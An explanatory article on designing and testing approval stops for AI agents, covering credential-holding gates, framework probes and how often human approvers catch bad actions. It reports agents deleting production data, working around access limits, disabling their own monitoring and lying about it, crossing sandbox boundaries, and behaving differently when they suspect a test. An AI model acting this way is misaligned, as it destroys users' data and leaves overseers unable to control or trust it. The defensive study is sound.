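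In this case, the text of the directive was probably still available to the agent. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent identified the directive it had broken, which was to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that deleting production data from a development session "should never be possible", and announced changes to make it harder. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code. Both changes limit what the agent can do, whether or not it follows an instruction to freeze.

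### A disposition trained into the model

Developers can also train a model to check with a person before it does anything drastic. A trained habit survives compaction and protects users who never thought to write a rule. But training cannot teach a model sold to thousands of firms that one firm's limit is $700 or that its finance manager is on leave. The developer also controls the habit, so a new version of the model may behave differently even if the firm changes nothing.

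The model also has to recognise when to stop, which models in the AgentAbstain tests often failed to do. Two developer reports from October 2026 describe related failures outside purpose-built benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's model, worked around a restriction on data access instead of stopping. In others, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. These cases matter for a sign-off stop because an agent that meets an obstacle does not always give up. For example, an agent that cannot pay an invoice in the normal way may look for another way to pay it.

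ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents that considered whether to keep safety monitoring in place, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One treated an earlier request not to send messages during a search as a reason to silence alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring connection and falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI has suggested the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

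These agents considered the question and reached the wrong answer, so a stronger habit of reflection would not necessarily have helped. If a model decides for itself whether it has permission, it could treat a remark such as "please get these invoices cleared today" as approval for a payment nobody has examined.

### A permission check in the harness

A check in the harness works whether or not the model remembers the rule. The check can be ordinary code or a separate model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is stricter than a sign-off stop because nobody can approve the action and let the run continue.

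Complete mediation is hard to achieve in the harness. A "pay supplier" tool is easy to inspect, but many coding agents also have a terminal tool that can run almost any command. To apply a payment rule to the terminal, the harness would have to work out what each command will do. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues point out in *Guarded Commits* (2026) that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict an agent's access to files and the network, but typically run its commands where they can access the user's own credentials. An agent that bypasses the payment tool may therefore already have the credential it needs.

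The agent must also be unable to change the check or to approve its own actions, as the hijacked Magentic-UI agent did. The OpenAI cases show that monitoring has the same weakness, since an agent can change the safety software during a routine task if that software is among the files it is working on.

People can also loosen the check. Before an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times story based on accounts from people familiar with the matter.

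Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about the event. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

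There were two possible stops, Kiro's request for authorization and a second person's approval. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Employees quoted in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* said that changes of this kind normally need a second person's approval, but that the engineers had not needed it in this case. They also said that Amazon's AI tools receive the same permissions as the person operating them.

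It is unclear from these accounts whether Kiro asked for approval and an engineer gave it, or whether the engineer's settings let it act without asking. Either way, one engineer's access was enough to delete a production environment. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have made the same mistake by hand, which is a good reason to attach the stop to the access itself, so that it applies equally to the engineer and the agent. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, moves toward this, although The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

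### A gate that holds the credentials

Outside services accept an instruction only with a credential, such as a password, key or access token. In the fourth arrangement, the gate, not the agent, holds the credential for the guarded action. If that action is a payment, the bank will refuse any request that does not come from the gate, even if the agent forgets the rule, misreads it or tries to get around it.

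Offices used to get some of this protection without planning it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of merging a change into a shared codebase. Before agents, the person who approved the merge typically also held the login that carried it out. With an agent, the software may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the merge can go ahead whatever the person decides.

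They propose three ways to keep the credential away from the agent, which a firm can combine:

- a separate service issues a short-lived token for one particular action, and only the gate receives it
- the network blocks the agent from reaching the bank or code host directly, so that requests have to pass through the gate
- the operating system confines the agent's tools so that they cannot read the credential and can only send the gate a request.

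Someone who took over the agent could then prevent actions from happening, but could not forge an approval or get past the gate.

That guarantee holds only if the gate, the log of approvals and the software that manages them all work as claimed and have not been compromised. The firm also has to find every other route around the gate. An old key in a settings file, or a browser in which the finance manager is still logged in to the bank, would let the AI system bypass it. Connecting a gate to each outside service also takes work, which is probably why so many products offer only a permission prompt.

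### A pause, step by step

Suppose the payments agent tries to pay a $640 bill from a supplier whose account number changed yesterday. An outside gate pauses the payment as follows.

1. The agent proposes the call. The model writes a request to pay $640 to a particular account for a particular invoice. No money has moved.
2. The harness suspends the run. The gate finds that the account number is less than 30 days old and holds the payment. If the model asked in the same answer to email the supplier that the money was on its way, the harness should hold that message as well.
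3. The harness saves the state. It stores the task so far, the pending request, and the steps already finished with their results. The manager may not answer until tomorrow, and the computer may restart before then. If the record of finished steps is incomplete, the resumed run could pay an earlier invoice twice.
4. The approver sees the action. The gate builds the screen from the payment instruction it is holding, together with the invoice and the old and new account numbers.
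5. The approver's decision goes back to the gate. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design it can be to approve, edit or reject, and the system stores it with the reviewer's identity and the time.
6. The run resumes. After an approval, the gate checks that the payment is still the one the manager saw, makes it once and reports the result to the model. After a rejection, the model learns that the payment did not happen.

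The last step is difficult, partly because a rejected agent still has its task and may try again with a different tool or a smaller amount. The gate has to check each new request as strictly as the first. An approved payment can also fail halfway, and if the bank's system does not respond, the gate cannot determine whether the money moved. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the gate retry with a label derived from the approval record, so that the receiving service can detect a repeat. If the bank does not use such labels, the gate cannot guarantee that the payment happens exactly once. Khan's tests of agent frameworks show that mistakes in these steps are common.

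### What the approval covers

If the gate records only that "Alice approved", the approval could cover almost anything. Suppose Alice approved sending $640 to the new account, and the model, on resuming, rewrote the request with a different amount. This can happen without bad intent, because language models do not always produce the same output twice. The approval record therefore has to include the exact arguments of the call, and the gate has to compare them with the pending call just before it acts.

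*Guarded Commits* uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, for the comparison. If even one digit of the account number changes, the hash no longer matches and the gate does not act. If Alice corrects the amount to $460, the record holds separate hashes of the original, the correction and the result, and the gate will carry out only the result.

Whether an approval is sound depends on the evidence the reviewer saw. Approving the $640 payment is sensible if Alice saw a confirmed letter about the new bank details, but reckless if she saw only the agent's assurance that they were correct. In the design, each type of approval has a list of required evidence, and the system freezes a copy of what it showed the reviewer. For a code change, the evidence includes the changed lines, automated test results and the project's policies. The system also records the version of the display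 software, because the display may have cut off part of a long attachment. If the reviewer follows a link to something outside the frozen copy, the system has no record that they saw it.

The decisions go into a ledger, a log to which the system can add entries but whose old entries it cannot alter. At the start of each guarded action, a separate component called the transaction manager fixes the policy version and the state of the ledger. The gate then acts only if four conditions hold:

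1. The route that the run actually took passed through the approval that this action requires. The record of the route comes from the surrounding software and never from the model.
2. The decision belongs to the same policy version and ledger state that the transaction manager fixed at the start.
3. The action matches the hash in the approval.
4. If the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, it passes extra checks. A reused approval needs the same policy version, an equivalent situation, an earlier reviewer whose authority is still valid, and a new ledger entry that leads back to an original decision.

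Under the first condition, a manager's approval of a refund cannot release a payment on another branch of the same task. The second condition matters if the firm lowers its limit from $700 to $300 while requests are waiting, because the gate will not combine a decision made under one limit with an action taken under the other.

These conditions do not require the gate to recheck the evidence before it acts on a fresh approval. The payments rule therefore still needs its 24-hour limit on approvals, and for large sums the gate should check the invoice again before paying. The design also assumes one decision-maker per gate, so the rule's requirement that two finance managers approve payments above $10,000 would need an extension that the researchers describe but have not built.

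### Testing the design on old decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the component that checks whether every route to an action passes through the right approval. It made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, some sound and some with an approval that was missing, of the wrong kind or covering only some of the routes. They have not tried the whole system in a working office.

The researchers then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data contained the reviewed item, the rebuilt copy had the same hash as the original. So the records are practical to keep, at least for text. The researchers also used the data to ask how many reviews a firm could skip by reusing earlier decisions in matching situations or by adding automatic rules. "Mismatch" in the table is the share of all decisions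 in which the shortcut's outcome differed from the person's choice.

| Type of decision | Number | Skipped by reuse | Mismatch | Skipped with rules added | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Publishing machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

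Reuse saved almost no work on code because two changes are rarely identical. The automatic rule for code skipped review when a change touched only documentation, and people had made a different decision in about 1% of all the reviews skipped in that setup. The translation rule skipped short passages from low-risk sources that had passed checks on vocabulary and structure, and people had made a different decision in roughly 63% of the cases it added. Many of those differences may be minor. When the researchers searched them for known patterns, they found that in most of the cases they could label, people had smoothed or reordered a sentence. The contrast is still useful for anyone writing an allow rule, because software can tell whether a change touches only documentation, but a translation can pass every automatic check and still read badly.

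The experiments did not test such a gate against an agent trying to get around it, or compare the design with an approval system already in use. The old data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority. The case for keeping credentials in an outside gate rests mainly on the argument that an agent cannot use a credential it does not have, and on incidents in which agents could act without a person's approval, or without a second person's.

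### Dividing the rule between the four places

A firm can put stops in more than one place. For the payments agent, the outside gate should enforce everything that software can check, including the account number, the amount, the totals and the identity of the approver. The harness should handle the pause and save the state. The prompt should cover matters of judgment, such as asking about an invoice whose wording seems strange, and tell the agent to report a rejection and stop. A trained habit of caution helps with cases that nobody wrote down. If the prompt or the habit fails, the agent may not ask a question that it should have, but the payment still has to pass the gate.

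Less dangerous actions may not justify the work of building a gate. If an agent moves mail to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days, a permission check in the harness is probably enough, provided the agent has no tool that can empty the folder. Paying suppliers and deleting production databases can justify a gate, because one mistake can cost more than building it. For these actions, the firm should remove the agent's credentials before deciding how to word the prompt.

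## How can a stop be tested before anyone relies on it?

A firm can require a manager's approval for payments, take away the agent's bank credentials and still be wrong about what happens when the manager clicks "reject". The software around the model may let an action through while the agent is supposed to be paused, or the model may try another way to make the payment. Testers can expect the software to give the same result each time they repeat a case, but a model's behavior varies from run to run and may change if it detects signs of a test.

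The software can be tested against a standard with four requirements. The first three come from Khan's guarantees for a hold: no gated action happens during the pause, a rejected action never happens, and no action happens twice. The fourth is that nothing more from a run takes effect after the system has reported its cancellation or timeout.

All four forbid something, so a gate that never released anything would satisfy them all. A test therefore also has to check that approved actions go through.

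### Testing the framework without a model

Khan's tests, which he calls probes, involve no AI model. The clauses concern how a framework handles a set of tool calls once it has them, which doesn't depend on whether a model or a script proposed them. A script can submit exactly the same calls every time, while using a model would add randomness and reveal nothing more about the pause.

Each probe is roughly the smallest program that could break one clause. A fake tool replaces the real payment or email tool and adds a line to a log at the point where the real tool could no longer undo the action. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

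To test the first clause, the probe runs two branches at once, one that requests approval and one that calls the fake tool. If a line appears in the log while the run is waiting for approval, the framework has failed. The probe then rejects the request, but this doesn't remove the line. To test for repeats, the probe runs a step that calls the tool and then requests approval. After a "yes", the log should still hold only one line. To test the last clause, the probe starts a slow tool, cancels the run or lets a deadline pass, and keeps checking the log after the framework has reported the stop.

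Khan ran the probes on six open-source frameworks, and each result came out the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Action beside the gate runs during the pause | Finished action repeats after approval | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
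| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before the action | Not tested | Yes, with some tools | No, but it lands past the deadline |

LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks with a gate represent four independent designs. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test.

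### The action beside the gate

All five frameworks with a gate failed the first clause for the same reason. Suppose the payments agent's model issues two calls in one response, one to pay $640 to a supplier's new account and one to email the supplier that the money is on its way. Only the payment needs approval. The framework treats the calls as parallel branches of one step and pauses only the payment branch, so the email goes out while the manager is still reading the request.

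A faster manager would not help, because in every failing run the action finished within the step that raised the pause, before any program could have delivered a decision. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one gate. All 577 actions running alongside the gate in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the gate. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the leak by keeping side effects out of the gate's step.

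Khan calls the result a mismatch between what operators expect and what frameworks do, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug. The frameworks' behavior is partly defensible, since nobody had asked for approval of the email. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents workflows in which parallel steps each wait for their own human input, so a developer who wants the email to wait can give it its own pause. But the developer has to know to do this, and Khan found no framework documentation that warns of neighboring actions going ahead. A test that sends the gate one tool call at a time would not reveal the problem.

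### Repeats, cancellations and timeouts

LangGraph resumes a paused run by restarting the interrupted step from the beginning, and LangChain documents this behavior. If the step sent an email before it asked for approval, the email goes out twice. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK keep a record of finished work and do not repeat it. Developers who use LangGraph can put the approval request in a separate step, before anything that has a side effect.

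Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Programs often hand slow work to a separate thread, and cancelling the run stops the program waiting for that thread but doesn't stop the thread. In all five Python frameworks, a tool of this kind completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. In three of them, Khan also tried a tool written so that Python could interrupt it, and that tool stopped cleanly. In LangGraph.js, even the equivalent tool completed its action, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt it. Two payment tools that look identical to the agent may therefore behave differently when someone cancels the run.

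Timeouts varied most. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the action took effect after the program had reported the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids giving users a timeout that would not stop the tool. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect. A firm with a rule such as "reject after one working day" should find out which of these behaviors its system has.

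Moving to sturdier workflow software would solve only part of this. Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, an engine that records each finished step so that a program can recover from a crash. Temporal did not repeat finished actions, but a parallel action still ran during the approval wait. An action could also take effect after a cancellation unless its tool regularly checked in with the engine. Temporal's documentation does not rule out either behavior.

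### How often would the leak happen?

The probes show that a leak is possible. To estimate how often a model would create the conditions for one, Khan gave five models ten tasks, with 100 runs of each. Every task offered one consequential tool, such as a refund, and two that only looked up information. He counted how often a model requested the consequential action in the same answer as another call.

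GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of runs on a cleanup task and never on a transfer task, while Claude did so in 34% of runs on the transfer task and never on the cleanup task.

Three other models at first scored close to zero, but a check showed that they did not combine even harmless calls when Khan reached them through one intermediary service. With a different provider, Llama 3.3 70B rose from almost zero to 8%, including 90% on the cleanup task. DeepSeek stayed at zero. A firm should therefore test the model through the same service it will use at work.

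Next, Khan connected four live models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause (133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek). This happened every time a model combined the calls.

The 215 leaks came from a workflow in which Khan put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it. They confirm how LangGraph handles that layout and show how often the models' answers would trigger that behavior. The count does not measure how often a payment would go through without approval if the pause were on the payment's own branch. In the ten tasks, the other calls were lookups, which do no harm if they run while a manager is deciding.

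Results on ordinary work were milder. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Across 431 turns with tool calls, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 answers that requested a consequential action combined it with a lookup, so Khan describes the gap as latent.

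The exceptions involved the more dangerous combination, in which a model requests two or more changes at once. GPT-4o did this in 9 of its 52 answers with a consequential action. On five tasks that plainly called for two changes, such as deploying software and notifying people, it requested both together in all 500 runs. About 39% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 30% of its airline tasks need at least two changes. Claude never combined changes on τ-bench, but its developer could alter that behavior in the next version. Several of the tested models are already old, so a firm should measure the rate for its own model and tasks.

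Public bug reports are consistent with this. Khan found thirteen that directly describe one of these failures: five on parallel pauses, six on repeated work and two on cancellation. None describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but the reports are at best weak evidence that it is common.

### Fixes inside and outside the framework

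By July 2026, LangGraph's maintainers had merged a fix for single pauses and closed three bugs in the handling of parallel pauses. The general problem, that a step with two pending approvals runs again after only one answer, was still open as an enhancement request. This weakens the advice to give every action its own pause.

Khan also reported a fault in how LangGraph saves its state. If the program crashes at a particular moment, the same action happens twice on one machine and once on another. Several developers reproduced the duplicate action, and three proposed code changes would fix it.

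Khan's own repair is SoundGate, a small program outside the framework. Before a tool does anything with a side effect, it submits the action to SoundGate and proceeds only on the answer "release". Each action carries the identity of its run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats it, such as "refund for order 123". SoundGate checks the action in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
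2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The framework can still run branches in parallel, repeat a step or leave a thread running after a cancellation, but no submitted action takes effect until SoundGate releases it. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure that the probes had found in the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs produced no leaks. On 20 τ-bench shop tasks, it released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. The median check took 1.1 milliseconds, which is negligible in a task lasting more than half a minute. Keeping a crash-proof record on disk raised the time to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds in a separate load test.

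If a developer generates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate cannot detect a repeat. If two different refunds share a key within a run, SoundGate refuses the second, which is inconvenient but safe.

All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool with side effects must go through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect one, that tool acts without a check and nothing reports an error. Khan's wrapper for a tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but he considers finding every such tool in a large codebase the real work. A stronger arrangement has the operating system block all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly on first use. Tools that can act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

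Khan designed both the probes and the repair, so they would be expected to match. But his testing also found faults in SoundGate itself. In an early version, resubmitting a held action with the approval requirement switched off released it, and a later approval could then release it again. He found this by sending the program thousands of random sequences of requests and decisions. A firm that builds its own gate should expect similar bugs.

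### Testing the model's restraint

Software tests don't show what the model will do when a rule blocks what it is trying to do. This behavior matters most for stops that rely on an instruction or a trained habit, but it also matters for gates, because it includes how hard an agent will search for a way around them.

Anthropic tested something close to this before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, by placing its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

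The drop from 39% is large and probably reflects a real improvement in how the models behave in such tests. Even so, 3.1% is about one scenario in 32, which is far too often for an agent that could reach a bank credential. The rate also depends on how tempting the scenarios were, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting accidents with a firm's own agent.

### When the model suspects a test

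A further difficulty with these numbers is that a model may suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it otherwise would. But the tester cannot assume so. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of violations in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The test measures only the mixture:

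sa + (1 − s)b.

Suppose that s is 96% and the measured rate is 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, b is also 3.1%. If the model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, b is 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. This case is extreme, and its two figures come from different tests, but it shows that a low measured rate can reveal very little about an unsuspecting model unless the tester also knows how suspicion affects the model's behavior.

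Repeating the test gives less assurance if the model often suspects it is being tested. After 1,000 runs without a violation, a tester can normally be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in all but 40 of those runs, the tester can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 7% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested affects what models do. Anthropic had investigators examine each model's internal states during behavioral audits, and a judge model then scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to the model's choices. That awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate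 of the size or direction of the change in behavior.

A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. The second happened in 2026, when AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations.

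Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation therefore makes a passed test much less informative, but a failed test keeps most of its value.

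A gate that applies fixed rules does not have this problem, because it handles a scripted payment the same way as a real one. A firm should therefore rely mainly on tests of the gate and use tests of the model to find weaknesses.

### A test plan for the payments rule

The following plan tests the stop condition for the agent that pays suppliers' invoices. For the first four tests, the firm replaces the model with a script and the bank with a small program that accepts payment instructions and logs them. The firm uses the fake bank's log to judge whether a test passes, since the agent's own report could be wrong.

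| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Submits payments on either side of each limit, such as $700 and $700.01, or an account unchanged for 30 days and for 29. Then makes the supplier list unavailable. | The gate allows the first payment in each pair and holds the second. It holds every payment it cannot check. |
| Hold | Requests a held payment together with an email announcing it and a second payment that also needs approval. Restarts the harness during the pause, then approves only the first payment. | Nothing leaves before the approval. Afterwards the bank receives the first payment once, with the approved amount and account. |
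| Rejection | Rejects a payment, then submits it again, tries every other tool that can reach the bank, and sends a late approval. | The bank never receives the payment. |
| Timeout | Moves the clock past one working day without answering, then approves. In separate runs, cancels the task during a hold and shuts down the gate. | The bank receives nothing in any of these cases. |
| Live drill | Runs the real agent with the real managers and bank connection, using a $1 payment to a new account that the firm owns. | The payment waits, the right manager gets the request, and the bank receives $1 only after a "yes". |

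Trigger tests show whether the software applies the limits correctly, not whether the limits are sensible. They should include awkward cases, such as a payment in another currency or several small bills that together exceed $2,000 in a week. The software should refuse a payment to a recipient on the blocked list without sending a request to a manager.

Hold tests account for most of the work. Besides making parallel calls, the tester should change the amount after the manager has approved it, and crash the harness between the approval and the bank's response. If the bank cannot recognize a repeated instruction, the correct result of the crash may be a warning that someone has to check the account.

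Timeout tests do not have to take a whole day. Khan gave SoundGate a limit of half a second, let a request expire, and confirmed that neither a second submission nor a late but genuine approval could make it valid again. A payment approved within the limit still went through. When he tried to reach a gate that was not running, the tool did nothing.

The tests also need checking, because a faulty test can pass everything. The tester can raise the limit from $700 to $7,000 and see whether the trigger test fails. Khan put five deliberate faults into SoundGate, and his main set of tests caught four. The fifth appeared only when an approval and a cancellation arrived at almost the same moment, and to find it he needed a tool that tries the possible orders of events. A firm without such a tool should at least send an approval and a cancellation together many times.

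The live drill is the only test that includes the model, the managers and the bank at once. It should look like ordinary work, partly to give the model less reason to suspect a test. One run should take place when the usual manager is on leave, to see whether the deputy gets the alert after four working hours. Separate planted tests are needed to check whether managers notice a bad payment. The AISI incident shows why the agent's access should be limited during the drill to the systems it needs for the payment, with no access to live credentials.

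The firm should repeat the four scripted tests whenever it changes the framework, the gate or a payment tool, and the drill whenever it changes the model. Khan's results apply to particular releases, and an update can fix one fault or introduce another.

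## Do the people who approve catch the bad actions?

A gate can pass every software test and still release a bad payment, because it releases whatever a manager approves, whether or not the manager has read the request. Much of the evidence on how people answer approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

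A high approval rate doesn't prove that approvers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful approver will accept 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. People may reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangers were missed. But it does suggest that users who approve single commands with little scrutiny will read and dispute a plan for the whole job.

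Many users had also turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed entirely.

### What experiments find

Approval rates cannot show how many bad actions get through, because nobody knows how many of the approved requests were bad. Experimenters can measure this by planting bad requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

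Testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could come from differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts.

Two other experiments found higher catch rates under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had programmers review code that an agent had just finished.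 Some of it contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | Seven unrequested actions out of 18 | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in finished code, two per person | 39% (28 of 71) |

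These numbers measure different skills. Yan's participants reviewed only 18 requests in a session, each described in plain language, and met a bad action every two or three requests. That is about as easy as reviewing gets, yet they still approved four in ten of the bad actions. Some of those approvals were probably sincere, since a user may be glad of travel insurance they didn't ask for. Anthropic's testers faced the more realistic problem of one bad request in a long run of good ones. But they were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose database was at risk might check more carefully.

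None of the three averages reaches the 70% detection rate used to set the payments rule's $700 limit. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the same cost formula would put the limit near $3,700, because interrupting a manager who catches so few bad payments has little benefit.

People are also poor judges of their own reviewing. When programmers missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they gave a rating. Yan's participants reported high control over the assistant under every arrangement, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. A firm will therefore learn very little from surveying its managers about whether they read the requests.

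### Why approvers miss things

One explanation is approval fatigue, which fits the decline over Anthropic's sessions. Another is automation bias, in which reviewers trust a machine's output too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such reviewers as no longer keeping an independent understanding of the task. Rest would help a tired manager more than one who assumes that the agent has already compared the invoice with the purchase order.

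A third explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Once a machine does the routine work, people mainly supervise it and step in when it fails. But doing the routine work was how they kept their skill and their sense of what was going on, so the better the machine gets, the less prepared they are to step in. A finance manager who used to enter every payment would notice that a supplier had never billed on a Sunday before, but might miss it after two years of approving an agent's payments.

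In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so people have to judge its actions while it works. Current products make that job too demanding, because one person must pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of actions and foresee the consequences of each. Long use of automation then weakens the critical thinking and expertise that the job requires. Finally, developers may train new models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to review.

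Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment, in which fewer than one tester in seven caught a plainly dangerous command, supports the claim that current approval prompts are too demanding for people. Mitchell and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier post on approval fatigue, which gives only the 93% acceptance rate. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code passing its tests was correct. In the silent-defect study, programmers missed most of the defects even though they had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

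The evidence for lasting damage to skill is weaker. Some of the research that Mitchell and colleagues rely on concerns tasks unlike checking a payment, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that evidence initial. In the silent-defect study, which offers a more direct comparison, programmers who often delegated long tasks to agents caught as many defects as those who rarely did. Detection depended instead on skill in Python, the programming language of the tasks. Beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%.

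That result counts against the claim that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them, but does not refute it. With 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. And if heavy use of agents had turned an advanced programmer into an intermediate one, the loss would have appeared in the comparison by skill. Only a study that followed the same approvers for months or years could settle this. The last step, in which approvals from tired people train worse agents, is a plausible hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it a potential loop.

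Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. The most serious is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

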